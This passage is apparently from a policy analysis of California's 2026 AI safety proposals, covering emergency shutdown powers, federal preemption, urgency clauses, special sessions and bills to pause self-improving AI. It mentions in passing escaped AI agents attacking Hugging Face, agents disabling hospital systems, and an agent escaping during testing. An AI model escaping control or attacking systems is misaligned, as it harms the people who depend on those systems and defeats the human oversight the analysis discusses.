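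Legislators could limit the duty to copies that the developer controls, as they did in the final version of SB 1047. Developers could then comply, but the shutdown requirement would be nearly useless for open models, so the state would have to rely on testing before release. For example, an evaluator could check whether someone with a few thousand dollars could retrain the model to help with cyberattacks, since anyone who downloads the weights can try. Such testing would be a real burden on open developers, but it would be justified for the most capable models because their release can't be undone.

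Hugging Face objected to California's rules in 2024, and escaped AI agents attacked it in 2026. These events alone don't show whether the attack changed its position.

### Reaching beyond California

California's standards will probably affect AI models used outside the state. Training is expensive, so a developer that wants to sell in California cannot easily train one version of a model for the state and another for everyone else. It will probably use the version that meets California's standards everywhere. Rubio-Licht writes that without a federal framework, regulation will go only as far as a state's border, which understates California's influence.

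The same fact supports the second complaint, that Californians would be deciding for the whole country. States already do this to some extent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in cramped pens, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. Rules that a developer must follow to offer a model in California resemble that law.

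An emergency shutdown is harder to defend on this basis. The pork law stopped sales only in California, but a California official who shut down a widely used model would also cut off users in other states, such as a hospital in Ohio. Limiting the order to California customers would avoid this problem, but it would often be pointless because an agent can attack computers over the internet from anywhere.

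The best reply is that, under the test Saxena describes, the state could act only when the danger was imminent and the developer had failed to contain it. The hospital in Ohio might then be in as much danger as one in Los Angeles. Legislators could reduce the risk of overreach further by requiring officials to choose the narrowest measure likely to work.

### Too friendly to the industry, or too slow

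A critic who wants tougher rules might worry that California and the developers get along too well. Two months before the report, Curi observed that the state had become largely aligned with the frontier labs it was regulating. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed both of the September auditing laws, and frontier developers were already working toward the kind of kill switch Newsom wanted.

Industry support for a rule can be a warning sign, because large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or that require only what the large companies already planned to do. But a rule of the second kind is still useful if those plans change. OpenAI could decide next year that embedded auditors were slowing it down, and a law would require it to keep them.

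The November report also goes beyond what either company is known to have requested, notably by including a state power to limit recursive self-improvement. It is hard to describe the report as a favor to OpenAI so soon after the attorney general's lawsuit. Concern about influence is better directed at who will select and pay the auditors, which is still undecided. Anthropic's support for a state-run fund makes it harder for other developers to argue that only direct payment is workable.

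The recommendations came after the incidents that prompted them, and some could not take effect for months. That is probably not a good reason to reject them, because the danger doesn't seem to have passed and there still seems to be time to address it. The stronger version of this criticism is that compulsory verification will start after developers have made their most important decisions about automating research. Until the state designates its first IVO, an existing evaluator such as METR could check the figures that developers disclose about that research.

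## Washington's response and the route to legislation

Newsom released the November report in downtown Washington, although legislators in Sacramento would have to turn it into law. He told reporters and guests at a closed-door roundtable that the plan was "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well". The quotation comes from AJ (2026), which appears to be a Politico article reposted in *Huge*, a newsletter for Newsom's supporters.

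Reporters linked the choice of city to Newsom's ambitions. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) quotes Politico saying that he was presenting the plan as a national model while he "prepares for a likely presidential run".

A candidate's proposal can still be a good one, and a federal law would fix some weaknesses in a state law. A developer could not avoid the federal law by moving its automated research from California to Nevada, and a federal official who shut down a model would have clearer authority over users in Ohio than a California official would.

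Newsom made agreement with the White House less likely by attacking Trump directly in his press release. He also said he was acting "in the absence of any federal leadership", which is fair to Congress but a little unfair to the administration, given its June order to Anthropic.

### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress adopted California's framework, the effect on California would depend on whether the federal rules were a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gave them 48. Under a federal floor, developers would still have to meet California's deadline, while a ceiling would void it and give them 72 hours nationwide.

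Many advocacy groups had asked for a federal floor before Newsom's trip. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organizations including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked Congress to set strong rules and let states go further. They also wanted binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Newsom's template therefore already had some support in Washington, although much of it came from advocacy groups rather than members of Congress.

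Developers reasonably argue for a federal ceiling on state rules because fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Their argument is much stronger if the federal rules are good. If those rules are weak or absent, a ceiling would save companies money mainly by removing protections.

### What the president can do alone

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating similar language that November. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill.

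The order, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed federal agencies to use powers they already had:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI litigation task force to sue states over their AI laws. The attorney general set it up in January 2026.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some leftover federal broadband money from the states that had them.
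- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state rules on what AI models produce.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would replace conflicting state rules.

None of this cancels a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's agencies. It can displace a state rule only if a statute gives the president that power. Developers must keep complying with SB 53 unless a judge blocks it or Congress overrides it.

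The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal preemption move since the order, goes slightly further, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This is right about presidents but too strong about agencies in general, because an agency can displace state law by making a rule on a subject Congress has assigned to it. Congress has not assigned the safety of frontier models to either commission.

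The task force is a more serious threat because it can ask a judge to overturn a state law, which the president cannot do. It could argue that California is burdening commerce between states, but the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork rules makes that argument harder to win. A free speech argument may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. A developer or the Justice Department could make a similar argument against SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks. A requirement to let an evaluator examine a computer system looks more like an ordinary safety inspection and should be easier to defend.

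Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer from October, describes Colorado as the test case in court. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. A ruling on it might clarify how far states can regulate AI, but would probably settle little about catastrophic risk.

The threat to broadband money is real but limited. The program originally allotted California about $1.86 billion, and the order affects only the money left after the state pays for new networks. If California believes its rules might prevent a catastrophe, it is unlikely to drop them for part of that sum.

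So far the order has done little to discourage states from regulating AI. Six months after Trump's warning, they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California then passed its two auditing laws in September.

### What needs an act of Congress

Only Congress can preempt state AI laws as a group. In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the December order had called for. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, bar states from regulating AI development, and create no new federal AI regulator. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection.

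Under such a statute, California would lose most of what the November report recommends, because embedded evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) regulate development directly. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI would be more likely to survive, since it relies on general unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed in June with a bipartisan draft. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law. The preemption would cover state laws "related to AI development", according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

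Courts would have to interpret that phrase. A limit on how much research a model may do is plainly about development, but an order to shut down a model that customers are already using might not be. A duty to report an agent's escape during a test could be read either way.

If Congress passed such a bill in March 2027, California could not enforce rules on AI development until March 2030. Some people expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) more than two years before then, by the summer of 2027. When the draft came out, a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The incidents of summer 2026 made the complaint look stronger.

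The midterm elections changed the prospects for legislation again, as Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A bill that preempts state laws and offers nothing in return has probably become harder to pass. Congress could still agree to some preemption in exchange for real federal standards, and Trahan's part in the June draft shows that at least one Democrat was willing to consider such a deal.

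Any bargain would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development but might not act quickly. On December 7, Newsom was still complaining that Washington was too focused on blocking the states (McCormick, 2026, *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan*).

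The risk of preemption is a reason for California's legislators to write bills carefully rather than wait. They could put each major duty in a separate part of the law and state that if a court or Congress removes one part, the others remain in force. California might then keep incident reporting and the power to deal with dangerous models already in use, even if a federal ban blocked state rules about development.

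### What California can do without a new law

Newsom planned to issue his executive order on preparing state agencies in the second week of December. According to Wolffe, Newsom also wanted the order to draw attention to bills that four lawmakers had drafted from the 85-page report.

State agencies can prepare a good deal under existing law. The Government Operations Agency must already write criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and could write them with embedded evaluators in mind. The Office of Emergency Services could hire technical staff and invite companies to report incidents that fall outside SB 53's narrow definition. Agencies that buy AI products could require outside audits in their contracts, which would affect any developer that wanted to sell to the state.

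But agencies cannot change the definitions or the reporting deadline that the legislature wrote into SB 53, or fine a developer for exceeding a limit on automated research. Those steps require a bill, as does making evaluators compulsory.

Emergency shutdown is a partial exception. Under the California Emergency Services Act, a governor who proclaims a state of emergency can issue orders with the force of law, and the act lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a proclamation. If AI agents were disabling hospital computers across the state, the governor could try to order their developer to suspend them. The developer might object that an accident is not terrorism, or that the act was never meant for such cases. A law specifically authorizing shutdown orders would let officials avoid that dispute during an attack.

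When a reporter asked whether the planned executive order was an attempt to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job. His successor, Becerra, can revoke or rewrite the order on his first day in office, so preparation will continue past January only if Becerra wants it to.

### Why an immediate law needs two-thirds

An ordinary bill needs a simple majority in each house, 41 of 80 votes in the Assembly and 21 of 40 in the Senate. A bill with an urgency clause, which makes the law take effect at once, needs 54 and 27. It must also state why the public's peace, health or safety requires immediate action.

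The state constitution sets this higher requirement because voters can't challenge an urgency law by referendum, as they can most other new laws. To challenge one of those, opponents have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes in the last election for governor, or roughly half a million. If they succeed, the law stays on hold until voters decide.

The possibility of a referendum matters more for AI than for most subjects because a signature drive costs millions of dollars, which is very little for a leading AI company. A developer that lost in the legislature could use a referendum to delay a shutdown law for a year or more, even if voters eventually approved the law. The bail industry used one to suspend California's 2018 law abolishing cash bail, and voters rejected that law two years later. Legislators therefore have a reason to seek a two-thirds vote even for a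 provision that could wait a few months.

In the outgoing legislature, Democrats held 60 Assembly seats and 30 Senate seats, enough to reach two-thirds on their own if they lost no more than six votes in the Assembly and three in the Senate. Both auditing laws show how legislators can win wider support by weakening a bill, and a two-thirds requirement would increase the pressure to do so.

An urgency law also may not create an office or change an existing office's duties. A bill creating an AI safety commissioner could therefore not use an urgency clause, and a bill giving an existing official the power to shut down models might face a lawsuit over whether it changed that official's duties.

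### What a special session would change

Wolffe reported that laws passed in a special session would take effect immediately. That is true only if they also have an urgency clause.

A special session would also let legislators start sooner, because it has no waiting period for bills. In a regular session, neither house may act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members agree to waive the rule. The new legislature took office on December 7, so its first bills cannot get a hearing before January 7 without a waiver. Newsom leaves office on January 4, so a special session was his only realistic chance of signing any of these recommendations into law.

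| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | The new legislature takes office and members can introduce bills |
| January 4, 2027 | Becerra succeeds Newsom |
| January 7, 2027 | Committees can start hearing bills introduced on December 7 |
| May 1, 2027 | Deadline for the Government Operations Agency to publish IVO criteria |
| Mid-September 2027 | Legislators finish the year's regular session |
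| Mid-October 2027 | Deadline for Becerra to sign or veto the last bills |
| January 1, 2028 | Most laws from the 2027 regular session take effect |

On November 23, Newsom told the Sacramento Press Club that he would "love" to call a special session but needed a partner. As of November 26, no legislative leader had publicly committed to one, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). A governor can call a session alone, but he cannot make legislators pass anything, and they can adjourn without voting. A failed session would have embarrassed a likely presidential candidate and might have made the recommendations look less popular than they were.

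Recent experience suggests that even a successful special session would take some time. Newsom called one after Trump's election in November 2024 to pay for lawsuits against the new administration. Legislators convened on December 2, and he signed the bills on February 7. Those bills mostly provided money, so a law defining RSI or specifying who chooses a developer's auditor could take longer.

Like AVERI, the grassroots campaign AI Special Session wants a session anyway. On its home page, *Newsom*, it asks supporters to call their officials and tell them to pass the recommendations before Newsom leaves. The campaign also wants legislators to go further than the report on automated research. It quotes the report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The Government Operations Agency would instead give the state a standby power to impose one when such research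 creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaigners fear it may be too late by the time this danger is clear.

A cap now would stop useful work, including safety research, before officials have measured how much of that work models are doing. But a standby power helps only if officials recognize the danger in time and are willing to act against some of the state's richest companies. The power would be more dependable if the law set a trigger, such as requiring a developer to pause for review when models do more than a fixed share of its research.

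### The bills of December 7

On December 7, the first day they could, legislators introduced a "landmark legislative package" that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that developers have emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Two Bay Area senators introduced the legislation with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta (The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026)). One is probably Josh Becker, who announced a bill on the pace of AI development in October, before the November report. He said on his own page that he wanted safety to keep pace with innovation (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). Senator Jerry McNerney,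 who wrote the IVO law, has separately proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

Bonta's involvement is useful because his office enforces SB 53 and would probably enforce whatever replaces it. He had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier under laws that weren't written for AI, so he knows what a more specific statute would need to contain. His involvement also lets the companies argue that the state's chief prosecutor is writing rules to suit his own cases.

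KTVU describes the main proposal as a moratorium, while CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* refers to "speed limits". A moratorium would stop a kind of research until some date or until a condition was met, while a speed limit would let it continue more slowly, for example by requiring a safety review after each large gain in capability. The package could include both, with a pause until the state had evaluators ready and a limit afterward.

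A moratorium that applied from the start would go beyond the November report, which advised against an immediate cap. It would also be the hardest provision to defend in Washington, because the White House asked Congress in March to stop states from regulating development at all. If the bill passes in the regular session without an urgency clause, the moratorium would not take effect until January 1, 2028, and companies could continue the research it is meant to pause until then.
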